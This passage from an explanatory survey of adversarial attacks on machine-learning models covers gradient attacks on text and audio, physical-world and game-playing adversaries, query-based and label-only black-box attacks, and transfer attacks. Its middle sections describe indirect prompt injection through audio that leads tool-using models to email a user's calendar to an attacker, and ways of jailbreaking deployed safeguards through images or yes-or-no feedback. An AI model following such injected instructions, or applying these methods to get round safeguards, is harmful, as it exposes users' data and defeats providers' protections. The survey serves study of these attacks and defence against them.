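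The attack could also hide speech by making the transcript empty, or put a sentence into classical music. The sound added to the music was louder, at 20 decibels below the music itself. Making one example took about an hour on a single graphics card. Carlini and Wagner fed all the files directly into the network and never played them through a loudspeaker.

### Text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a letter slightly more like another letter. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed that the gradient is useful anyway. They write a text as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each position and a column for each character of the alphabet. Each row has a single 1, in the column of the character that stands there. Replacing character a with character b at position i turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so the estimated change in the loss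 is

∂L/∂xᵢᵦ − ∂L/∂xᵢₐ,

where xᵢₐ and xᵢᵦ are the cells for the old and the new character. The gradient has an entry for every cell, including those of characters that are absent from the text. Suppose that at one position it is 0.2 for the current letter "d" and 1.5 for "P". Swapping them should then raise the loss by about 1.3.

A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows 13,800 single swaps, and one backward pass ranks them all.

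Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this with full access to a network that sorts news articles into four topics. They allowed changes to at most a tenth of the characters, and each altered word had to be outside the network's vocabulary, so that one real word would not turn into another. The attack fooled the network on more than 90% of articles, even when they counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. In one article about South Africa, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the network's answer from world news to science and technology. People sorted the altered articles almost as well as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.7% against 87.5%.

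The ranking is approximate because the gradient describes the slope at the current text, while a swap produces a different text. The attacker can't make the change smaller, as they could with an image. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) measured the error for swaps of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The best swap ranked first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time.

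Attackers therefore use the gradient to shortlist candidates and then test them. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack on language models, adds a string of tokens to a request and adjusts them until the model is likely to begin the reply the attacker wants. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes how, in each round, the attack uses the gradient to propose token swaps, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the swap with the lowest true loss. Because the attack checks the true loss, it can tolerate an inaccurate gradient.

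The need to preserve meaning often restricts attacks on text more than discreteness does. Ebrahimi and colleagues also attacked a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, by swapping whole words. They required each new word to be close in meaning to the original and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words. With one or two swaps, they could fool the network on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. The strings that Greedy Coordinate Gradient adds can be gibberish, because an attacker typing into a chatbot doesn't need to deceive a human reader. The two attacks work in much the same way, so a low success rate under strict limits on meaning is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

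Some recent audio-language models, which are language models that also take in sound, make sound discrete too by replacing each short stretch with the nearest entry in a fixed list of audio tokens. This step has no useful gradient. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the nearest entry when they run the model but a weighted mix of entries when they compute the gradient. The method worked well on models with more than 16,300 audio tokens. On SpeechGPT, which has only 1,000, success ranged from 15% to 42% depending on the goal. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the short list, which leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from.

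### Files, traffic and records

Many models in security and finance receive only a list of features, such as how often each keyword appears, that a program has extracted from a file, a connection or a customer. An attacker who has the model's gradient can easily find a list for which the model gives the wrong output, but then needs a real file that produces that list, and there may be none. In 2020, Pierazzi and colleagues distinguished attacks in feature space, which change the list, from attacks in problem space, which change the object that the list describes.

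Suppose a detector of malicious network traffic uses three features: the number of packets, the total number of bytes and the average packet size. A connection has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, for an average of 500. An attacker following the gradient would raise the average to 600 and leave the other two features alone. No traffic can have those features, because 10 packets averaging 600 bytes contain 6,000 bytes. The attacker can instead add 100 bytes to each packet, but this also raises the total, which may make the connection look more suspicious. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features.

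An attack in problem space changes the object itself, such as a program file, rather than the features computed from it. Its success depends on which changes the attacker can make, whether the object still does what the attacker needs, whether it looks plausible to someone who inspects it, and whether the changes survive any cleaning before the model processes it. For example, adding code that never runs is an easy way to make malware look harmless, but it is useless if the defender strips out unused code first.

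To deal with the gap, attackers can either find a good list of features and then search for an object that comes close to it, or start with changes known to be safe and use the model only to choose among them. Biggio and colleagues used a simple version of the second approach against PDF detectors by only adding keywords, and Ebrahimi and colleagues did so by limiting their changes to synonyms.

The gap also means the attacker has to know more. Vassilev and colleagues point out that many gray-box attacks assume knowledge of the feature representation, and that this assumption matters in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare. Someone who has stolen a fraud detector's parameters, but not the program that computes its features, may know that feature 212 should go up without knowing which changes to a transaction would raise it.

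Attackers often can't change every field in a tabular record, and a record usually contains far fewer numbers than a photograph. A loan applicant can misstate an income but can't easily change a repayment history held by someone else, and the lender may compare the stated income with tax records. The advantage of knowing the gradient's signs grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is a factor of nearly 400 for a photograph of 150,000 numbers but only about 5.5 for a record of 30 fields. An attacker therefore can't rely on adding up thousands of tiny changes to a record, and large changes to a few fields are easier to check. Records are still not safe, because a model may rely heavily on one field that the applicant controls.

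### Attacks that have to work in the physical world

An attacker who edits a file knows exactly what the model will receive, but one who puts a sticker on a road sign can't control the distance, angle or light in which a camera captures it. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition and black and white stickers that fooled a road-sign classifier. Systems that also have to find the sign in a wider scene are harder to fool, because they process many overlapping regions at different scales and the attack has to work in all of them. A sticker that fools a research model may fail against a commercial car's traffic-sign system.

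The standard method for surviving such variation is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced for images. Instead of maximizing the loss on one picture, the attacker maximizes the average loss over many simulated conditions:

maximize E[ L(t(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where t is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or a blur, and E means the average over all of them. At each step the attacker draws several transformations, computes the gradient through each and moves in the average direction.

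With ten equally likely viewing angles, one pattern might raise the loss by 5 from straight ahead but lower it by 1 from each of the other nine angles, an average change of −0.4. Another might raise it by 1 from every angle. An ordinary attack computed from the view straight ahead would select the first pattern, while expectation over transformation would select the second because its average is higher. This method requires a reasonable simulation of the conditions, but no observations of the target at work. The change usually has to be larger and more visible, since one pattern has to work in every case.

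Adversarial recordings must also withstand distortion from the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. Early targeted attacks on speech recognition failed when played aloud. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes recordings that survived realistic simulations of those distortions. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports tests through the air against audio-language models, including Qwen-Audio. Recordings designed with simulated room echo succeeded against Qwen-Audio 70% to 100% of the time for three kinds of attacker, far more often than recordings designed without it. Making the added sound louder was not enough by itself, and success fell as the playback distance grew from one meter to three.

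Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return, and radar does the same with radio waves. Vassilev and colleagues class lidar as a kind of imaging, and a network that processes lidar measurements has gradients like any other network. But an attacker outside a car can't edit the measurements directly, and has to place an object that reflects the beams in the right way or send false pulses with the right timing. Some measurements that would fool the network may therefore be physically impossible to produce.

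### Moves in a game

In a board game, the attacker influences the opposing program's input only by playing legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an adversary against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and its users set the amount of search in "visits" per move.

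The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, because the adversary could evaluate the network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has this access. For an image classifier, the equivalent would be unlimited queries that each return a score for every class.

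The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing when the scoring rules favored the adversary. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second adversary lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

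Human amateurs beat both adversaries, so neither was simply a better Go player than KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the second adversary's games and used its strategy without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The adversary needed a great many queries to find the weakness, but the expert could exploit it with no access beyond an ordinary game.

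In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The existing adversary nearly stopped winning. After further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one of these they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. In the other they replaced the type of network that KataGo uses, which processes the board in small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. New adversaries beat all of them:

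| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Different adversaries produced these results, and some depended heavily on the amount of search. The one that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The adversary that won 65% against the December 2023 network won 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work. The 91% result came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, while the other adversaries still relied on rings.

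The defenses did make attacks require more computing power, and each trained defense worked well against the attacks it had trained on. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing power as the defending side. Even so, the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits needed less than 5% of the computing power used for the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues had chosen Go partly because it seemed to favor defense, with a narrow set of legal moves and a program already far stronger than people.

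### Three routes to the model

An attacker can use the system directly, as the photo service's paying customer does. This usually gives them answers to learn from, but the owner can limit or close the account. Another way is to alter a physical scene, which requires no account but usually gives the attacker no answers. They can also put material where the system will later read it, such as a web page, an email, a shared document or a recording of a meeting.

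This last route has become much more important with language models, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of tokens. Text inside a document can therefore act as an instruction, and prompt injection attacks exploit this. Chen and colleagues distinguish a direct form, in which the attacker is the user and controls the whole input, from an indirect form, in which a third party controls only the data. In an indirect attack, for example, a user asks an assistant to summarize a page that contains a sentence telling the assistant to do something else.

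The attacker needs no account on the target system. In the simplest case they don't need gradients either, because a plainly worded instruction is enough if the model follows it. However, they don't know what the user will ask and may never see the reply. The person who could post one image to the photo service and saw nothing afterwards was in a similar position. If that service used a language model that could delete posts or send messages, that person could also try to trigger those actions.

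Chen and colleagues studied the case where the data is audio. Their attacker knows the model's parameters but controls only a recording and can't see the user's instructions. They therefore used expectation over transformation, averaging the loss over sample instructions instead of camera angles. They optimized 15-second recordings on 100 instructions, shaping the changes to sound like natural room echo, and tested them on 100 other instructions. Across 13 models and six kinds of misbehavior, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%. On Voxtral-Mini, recordings optimized for a single instruction worked 18% to 65% of the time with other instructions. Averaging over many instructions raised this above 77% for every kind of misbehavior.

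Three of the models could use tools such as web search, a calendar and email. One recording was meant to make the model read the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. It succeeded 95% of the time on one model and 83% on another, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user for confirmation before sending. Longer recordings made the attack harder. With 15 seconds altered, success on the smallest model fell from 97% in a one-minute recording to 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised it to 89%.

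These figures depend on having the parameters, although some of the recordings also worked, less reliably, on commercial voice agents built on related models.

### Systems with several kinds of input

A chatbot that accepts text, images and sound is at least as exposed as its weakest input, because an attacker can choose among them. If an attack through each input fails 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, an attacker who tries all three succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Even if the designers made two of the inputs unbreakable, the attacker would still succeed 10% of the time through the third.

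Adding a kind of input to a model also adds a component that can be attacked. Many audio-language models use an encoder, a separate network that turns sound into numbers for the language model. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes an attack on the encoder alone. For each of three target commands, one fixed noise pattern worked on many different recordings, with average success rates of 72.8% to 92.6% across test collections. Random noise did not trigger the commands. So an attacker might need only the parameters of a public encoder, even if the language model that uses it is secret.

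Images can also get around safeguards that work for text. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes tests with BLIP-2, a model that takes images and text. An altered picture of a traffic light led the model to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket, and altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses overall.

Additional inputs can instead make an attack harder when they describe the same thing and the system requires them to agree. If a car brakes only when its camera and its lidar both report an obstacle, an attacker who wants it to brake for nothing has to fool both. With the same 10% chance of fooling each sensor and independent failures, the attack has a 1% chance of success. But requiring agreement also makes it easier to get the car to miss a real obstacle, because fooling either sensor is enough.

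Vassilev and colleagues cite some work in which multimodal models resisted attacks better, but they conclude that redundant information alone doesn't make a model robust. In several tasks, attacking one modality was enough to defeat the whole model. This is probably because the inputs agree in ordinary training data, so the model never learns what to do when one contradicts the rest. Designers can train for this, but the amount of training needed grows with the number of combinations they have to cover. Other researchers have attacked several modalities at once, so designers can't assume that the modalities fail independently. For example, a single roadside object could have a shape chosen to fool the lidar and a painted pattern to fool the camera.

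## How does an attack work when the attacker can only send queries?

Because the photo service's paying customer can't compute a gradient, they submit a picture, read the answer, change the picture and submit it again. They learn more from score feedback, which includes the model's confidence in each label, because they can see when a small change makes "forbidden" slightly less likely. Label feedback gives only the final decision, which a small change usually doesn't affect.

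### Measuring a gradient

With scores, the attacker can measure the gradient. They work out the loss L(x) from the scores for the original picture, brighten pixel i by a small amount h, and work out the loss again. The slope at that pixel is roughly the change in the loss divided by the change in the pixel:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)] / h,

where eᵢ is 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. This estimate, a finite difference, takes one query for each number in the picture, plus one baseline query for L(x).

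A more accurate version subtracts the loss of a darker copy from that of a brighter one and divides by 2h. Near x, the loss is about L(x) ± h·gᵢ + ½h²·cᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope and cᵢ the curvature. The curvature term is the same for both copies, so the subtraction cancels it. This method requires two queries per number. The network Inception v3 accepts photographs of 299 by 299 pixels in three colors, or 268,203 numbers, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). Projected gradient descent needs a new gradient at every step.

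*ZOO* (2017) made the idea workable by adjusting only some pixels at a time instead of estimating the full gradient first. Its results were comparable to those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which needs the model's parameters, though ZOO took more iterations.

An attacker who doesn't know the signs of the weights can still fool the linear classifier from the white-box discussion, which has 10,000 inputs and a margin of 0.5 to cross. They send one baseline query, then raise the first input by the permitted 0.01 and query again. If the score falls by 0.0001, they keep the change. If it rises by 0.0001, they lower the input by 0.01 from its original value instead, without needing another query to check. They repeat this with the next inputs, and each query after the baseline reveals one sign and lets them reduce the score by 0.0001. After 5,000 inputs the score is exactly at the threshold, so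 the attack needs 5,001 inputs and 5,002 queries, whereas the engineer with the parameters needed no queries.

### Changing every pixel at once

Ilyas and colleagues save queries by changing the whole picture in a random direction. They draw a random number for every pixel, collect these in a list u, and submit both x + σu and x − σu, where σ is small. After m such pairs, the gradient estimate is

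ĝ = (1/2σm) · Σ [L(x + σuⱼ) − L(x − σuⱼ)] · uⱼ.

For one pair, the difference between the two losses is about 2σ(g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + …), where the g's are the true slopes. Dividing by 2σ and multiplying by u gives g₁u₁² + g₂u₂u₁ + … as the entry for pixel 1. The random numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so over many draws u₁² averages 1 and u₂u₁ averages 0, which leaves g₁, the true slope for pixel 1.

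With few draws, the leftover cross terms are far larger than the slopes. Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 queries per estimate, or 25 directions to estimate 268,203 slopes. They used the signs of each estimate to take one step of projected gradient descent. The median attack on Inception v3 took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

Even such poor estimates are useful. In the linear example, changing every input by 0.01 in a random direction moves the score by about 0.01, and one query shows whether to use that direction or its opposite. Testing a single input gains only 0.0001. When the attacker combines k random directions, the gain grows roughly with √k, so early directions add much more than later ones. The table gives the number of queries, not counting the baseline, for three margins.

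| Margin to cross | Testing one input at a time | Random directions, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 501 | about 40 |
| 0.1 | 1,001 | about 160 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | about 4,550 |

Random directions hardly help with the original margin of 0.5, which is half of the most that full knowledge could achieve, but they help a great deal when the margin is small compared with what the budget allows, as it usually is for image networks. Carlini and Wagner could make Inception v3 output any label by changing the lowest bit of each pixel, whereas Ilyas and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 levels out of 255. With that much room, an attacker needs only a very rough estimate of the gradient.

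The linear example also makes the attack look harder than it is in practice, because all its weights have the same size. In a real network, some pixels matter much more than others. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which getting the signs right for the top 20% to 30% of gradients was enough for success rates above 70%. Neighboring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so an attacker can treat a block of pixels as one input and search through hundreds of blocks instead of 150,000 numbers.

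### Searching without a gradient

If changing blocks of pixels works, the attacker may not need to estimate a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. It first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each color value in a stripe by the full budget. It then picks a square at a random position, raises or lowers the color values across it by the full budget, and sends one query. If the correct label's lead over the next-highest-scoring label has shrunk, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another square.

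The squares start large to make quick progress, then shrink for later corrections. In a run of 10,000 queries, their area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, and four more times after that. Squares suit convolutional networks, which process an image through small square windows.

For untargeted attacks on photographs, the Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier method of its kind. It also works against defenses that flatten or scramble the gradient, since it never uses one. On some standard benchmarks it beat gradient-based attacks that had full access to the model. An attacker with full access can run the Square Attack too, so these results reflect the weakness of those gradient-based attacks more than any advantage in knowing less.

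### Following the boundary with yes-or-no answers

If the service replies only "allow" or "block", brightening one pixel of a blocked picture almost never changes the reply, so a finite difference is zero nearly everywhere. Most label-only attacks therefore concentrate their queries at the decision boundary, where the reply switches.

They usually start on the far side of the boundary, with an input that the model already labels differently from the original. This can be the original picture under heavy random noise for an untargeted attack, or a real picture of the target class for a targeted one. Either one differs from the original by far more than the perturbation budget allows, so they then move it toward the original while keeping the wrong label.

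The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), was the first effective attack on complex natural images that used only the model's predicted label. At each step, it makes a small random change that brings a misclassified picture closer to the original, then queries the model for its label. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries another. The final changes were about as small as those of gradient-based attacks, but the method is slow, partly because it doesn't use information from the changes it rejects.

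Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected moves as well. Their method repeats three operations.

The attack begins by using bisection to find the model's decision boundary. The attacker has the original picture, which the model classifies correctly, and another that it misclassifies. They submit the picture halfway between the two. If the model misclassifies the midpoint, it replaces the misclassified picture, and otherwise it replaces the correctly classified one. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance.

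At the boundary, the attacker estimates which way leads deeper into the wrong label. They add B tiny random changes to the boundary point x, one at a time, and record φ = +1 when the model gets the result wrong and −1 when it gets it right. The estimate is

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δuᵦ) · uᵦ,

where each uᵦ is a random direction and δ is a small number. Changes that lead to the wrong label count as they are, and changes that lead back to the right one count in reverse, so the average points away from the correct side.

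The attacker then tries a large step along v, shrinking it until the model gets the resulting input wrong. From there they bisect toward the original again.

A two-dimensional example shows why this brings the input closer to the original. Suppose the original is at (0, 0) and the model misclassifies every point on or to the right of the vertical line x = 3. The attack starts at (6, 8), a distance of 10 from the original. Bisection toward the original stops at (3, 4), a distance of 5. From the random changes, the attacker learns that the wrong label lies to the right, and a step of 3 in that direction leads to (6, 4). Bisection from there stops at (3, 2), a distance of 3.6. Another round reaches (3, 1), at 3.16, and the next reaches (3, 0.5), at 3.04. The nearest misclassified point is (3, 0), at a distance of 3.

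If the decision boundary is curved, the attack can settle on a point that is closer to the original input than neighboring points on the boundary, but not the closest. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump succeeded more often than the Boundary Attack and made smaller changes to the input.

### Why labels cost more

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright attribute the difficulty to yes-or-no answers carrying less information than scores, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the linear example, an attacker at the boundary who records only whether the score rose or fell needs about 7,150 random directions instead of 4,550. Finding the boundary adds perhaps twenty queries. An attack using labels would then need less than twice as many queries as one using scores.

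A label-only attack needs extra queries mainly because it has to stay at the boundary. Even a short distance away, every small change gets the same label, so the attacker learns nothing. The boundary of a real network is curved, so each step leaves it, and the attacker has to find it again and make a new estimate of the direction. The random changes used for that estimate also have to be very small, or the curve distorts it. A label-only attack also normally starts far outside the budget and has to work its way in, while an attack with scores starts at the original picture and stays within the budget.

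Ilyas and colleagues used a substitute for the missing score instead of relying on the boundary. They added slight random noise to a picture 50 times and counted how often the target label came back. The count can replace the score because a picture well inside the target class keeps its label under noise more often than one near the edge. They then estimated the gradient of this count, which took 50 queries for every one in their ordinary attack. The median attack took 2.7 million queries.

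In 2018, one commercial image service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack using all scores would have cost about $22, and the median attack using only labels about $6,500. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, and at that rate the label-only attack would have taken 25 hours.

### How many queries does an attack take?

According to NIST's taxonomy, recent black-box attacks need relatively few queries, "typically less than 1000". Other papers give figures of tens of thousands or more. Both are right, but for different tasks.

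Vassilev and colleagues base the figure on one paper, *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020). Its experiments include attacks on Inception v3 that change each pixel by at most 0.05. Ilyas and colleagues used the same network and limit, so the results fit in one table. Sign-OPT is an earlier label-only attack that Shukla and colleagues ran for comparison.

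| Attack | Answers seen | Goal | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | Targeted | 99.2% | Median 11,550 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | Targeted | 93.6% | Median 49,624 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Label only | Targeted | 90% | Median 2.7 million |
| Sign-OPT | Label only | Untargeted | 7.5% | Average 706, limit 1,000 |
| Shukla and colleagues | Label only | Untargeted | 44.3% | Average 72, limit 1,000 |

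The attacks that needed few queries were untargeted, which is an easier goal. Inception v3 has 1,000 labels, many of them closely related, such as breeds of dog, and an untargeted attack succeeds with any of the 999 wrong ones. The researchers also chose the limit of 1,000 queries, and more than half of the attacks on this network reached it and failed. The average of 72 queries counts only the successes. With the failures included, the attack used about 1,330 queries per success. On VGG16, an easier network where 78.5% of attacks succeeded, it used about 310.

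An average of 72 queries is still very low for an attack that sees only labels. Shukla and colleagues search through coarse patterns, from 5 by 5 to 18 by 18 blocks in each color, and enlarge each one to cover the photograph. They choose the next pattern by Bayesian optimization, which keeps a running estimate of how promising each untried pattern is. But every failed pattern gets the same reply, that the label hasn't changed, and the attack stops at its first success. The optimizer therefore has only a record of failed patterns to work from, so it spreads its guesses out. In principle, the attacker could list all the patterns before sending the first query.

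The attack therefore works because its designers knew that coarse, smooth patterns fool image networks in general. A separate test supports this. With a limit on the total Euclidean length of the change, patterns built from smooth waves fooled the network ResNet-50 on 66.7% of images, while patterns built from random vectors, with about the same number of adjustable values, fooled it on 33.3%.

Results also depend heavily on the perturbation budget. When Shukla and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the change to 20, their attack fooled Inception v3 on 39.9% of images within 1,000 queries. At a length of 5, it succeeded on 11.4% and HopSkipJump on 1.6%. They say that HopSkipJump needs more than 10,000 queries to reach small changes, and that the older methods come close to their own success rates only with 50,000 to 100,000 queries or more.

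So the NIST figure applies to an attacker who can accept any wrong label, doesn't mind a visible change and has other pictures to try if one fails. The photo service's customer may have fewer options, because they want one particular photograph to pass and the only wrong answer available is "allow".

### Label-only attacks since 2020

Recent label-only attacks mostly search among patterns that push every pixel up or down by the same amount, so they only have to find the sign of each pixel's change, as in the linear example. RayS, which Liu and colleagues describe, starts by pushing every pixel up and uses bisection to find how large the push must be to change the label. It then tries reversing the push on halves of the picture, then quarters, eighths and so on, and keeps each reversal that lets a smaller push change the label.

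Bisection uses the most queries, because RayS repeats it for many candidate patterns. *ADBA* (2024) replaces most of it with a comparison. The attacker tries two patterns at the same strength. If only one changes the label, that pattern is better, and the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where either one crosses the boundary.

Liu and colleagues improve the starting pattern by deriving it from the frequencies in the original picture, which takes no queries. They then reverse regions that follow the pattern's own shapes instead of cutting the picture into equal parts. Equal parts often mix pixels whose values should increase with pixels whose values should decrease, so the gains cancel out. The method, designed for attacks that send fewer than 100 queries, did better than earlier label-only attacks on standard image collections and on commercial services, especially when it could send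 few queries.

Targeted attacks remain much harder, mainly because the attacker has trouble finding any pattern of pixel changes that leads to the target label. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how rare such patterns are. It compared a photograph with a picture from an unrelated class, noted whether each pixel was brighter or darker in the second picture, and shifted the photograph's pixels in that pattern by up to the full range of brightness. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, only 0.5% of these patterns produced the target label at any size of shift, compared with 10.1% when the second picture came from the target class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the shares were 21.5% and 38.7%.

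An attacker on ImageNet would thus try about 200 patterns with an unrelated picture before finding one that works at any strength, but about ten with a picture of the target class. Yuan and colleagues use pictures of the target class, vary them so that the patterns differ, and screen each pattern with a single query before using more queries on it. Their method beat five other label-only attacks at every limit tested: 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries. Even the highest limit is less than 0.2% of the 2.7 million queries of 2018, though success within these limits is far from certain.

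### When more information gives worse results

Suya and colleagues found that a targeted attack using the top label's score, an adapted version of the Square Attack, mostly did worse than SignFlip, which ignores the score. With scores for every label, attacks succeeded almost every time within 10,000 queries, while the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time. Suya and colleagues reported a success rate of just over 30% for their own top-score attack, so the top label's score may sometimes help, but far less than scores for every label.

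The likely problem is that the attacker can see the target label's score only while it is the top label, so an attacker who starts from the original photograph learns nothing about the target. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a picture of the target class and alternate between blending in the original and raising the target's score, which keeps the target as the top label. They made Google's Cloud Vision service label a photograph of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and ended with an image that differed from the skiers photograph by at most 0.1 per pixel.

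Used this way, a score shows how safely the picture is in the target class, but the attacker needs a direction toward the original that keeps the picture in that class. Raising the score uses queries without bringing the picture closer to the original, and SignFlip doesn't use queries for this. A company that published its top scores because of this result would still be taking a risk, because someone may well find a better way to use them.

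### Language models

For language models, the corresponding difference is whether the attacker sees probabilities or only text. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and some services return part of that list with the reply. An attacker who can read the probability of a reply they have chosen has score feedback, because that probability changes slightly with each change to the input. The term "black-box" covers both kinds of access. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) uses it for an attack that relies on the model's probabilities for chosen text and a budget of 50,000 runs.

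An attacker who sees only text is closer to having label feedback than probabilities. Suppose the photo service uses a language model as its moderator, and a change to the picture raises the chance of "allow" from 2% to 3%. If the service returned probabilities, the customer could see the difference by querying each version once. With text alone, the customer would have to submit each version about 2,000 times and count the replies to be reasonably sure there was a difference. If the service always returns the model's most likely answer, the customer would see "block" every time and couldn't detect the difference at all.

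*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), from work led by the UK AI Security Institute, found that one bit of feedback per query was enough to defeat safeguards that two leading companies had deployed. The attacks took 660,000 to 800,000 queries and cost a few hundred dollars, using accounts exempt from banning.

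## Can an attack built on one model work on another?

An attacker who can't query the photo service can still build an attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the service. Szegedy and colleagues tested such transfer in 2013. They trained several networks to recognize handwritten digits, computed changes that made one network misclassify every digit, and ran the altered digits through the others. Changes made for a network with two layers of 200 units fooled a smaller network of the same kind on 20% of digits, but fooled a network built on an autoencoder, which learns to compress images before classifying them, on less than 3%.

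The researchers then split the 60,000 training images into halves so that they could train two networks with no images in common. Changes made for one network, about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, fooled a differently built network trained on the same half 26% of the time. They fooled a network trained on the other half 6% of the time, compared with about 2% for random noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the success rates rose to 98% for the same half and 43% for the other half, while noise of that size still caused errors on fewer than 3% of digits. The networks evidently shared weaknesses that didn't come from any particular training image.

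### What partial agreement is worth

In the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, the size of the change determines how closely a surrogate must match the target. If the attacker takes the signs from a surrogate that agrees with the target on a share p of them, the expected shift is (2p − 1) × 1.0, as with any partial knowledge of the signs. This shift exceeds the margin of 0.5 only if the two models agree on more than 75% of the signs. With 70% agreement the shift is 0.4 and the attack fails, and with 80% it is 0.6 and the attack succeeds.

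The 75% figure applies only to this margin and budget. An example that starts 0.1 from the threshold needs just over 55% agreement. If the attacker may change each input by 0.02 instead of 0.01, the shift doubles, and 62.5% agreement is enough for the original margin. Attacks built on the same surrogate can therefore fail on most examples at one budget and succeed on nearly all of them at a slightly larger one, much as happened with the digits.

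In a neural network the slopes differ in size, so counting signs is too crude. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use the angle between the two models' gradients instead. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change to ε, the attacker moves that far along the surrogate's gradient, and the target's loss rises by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the gradients. Someone with the target's parameters would get ε · ‖g‖, so cos θ is the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. When all the weights have the same size, it equals 2p − 1.

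The length of g measures the target's own vulnerability. A model whose loss changes steeply with its input is easier to fool through any surrogate. Demontis and colleagues tested digits, faces and Android malware, and found that complex targets trained with little regularization were easier to fool. They also found that simpler surrogates generally produced attacks that transferred better. The loss of a complex surrogate has many small bumps that other models don't share, and an attacker who follows its gradient climbs them.

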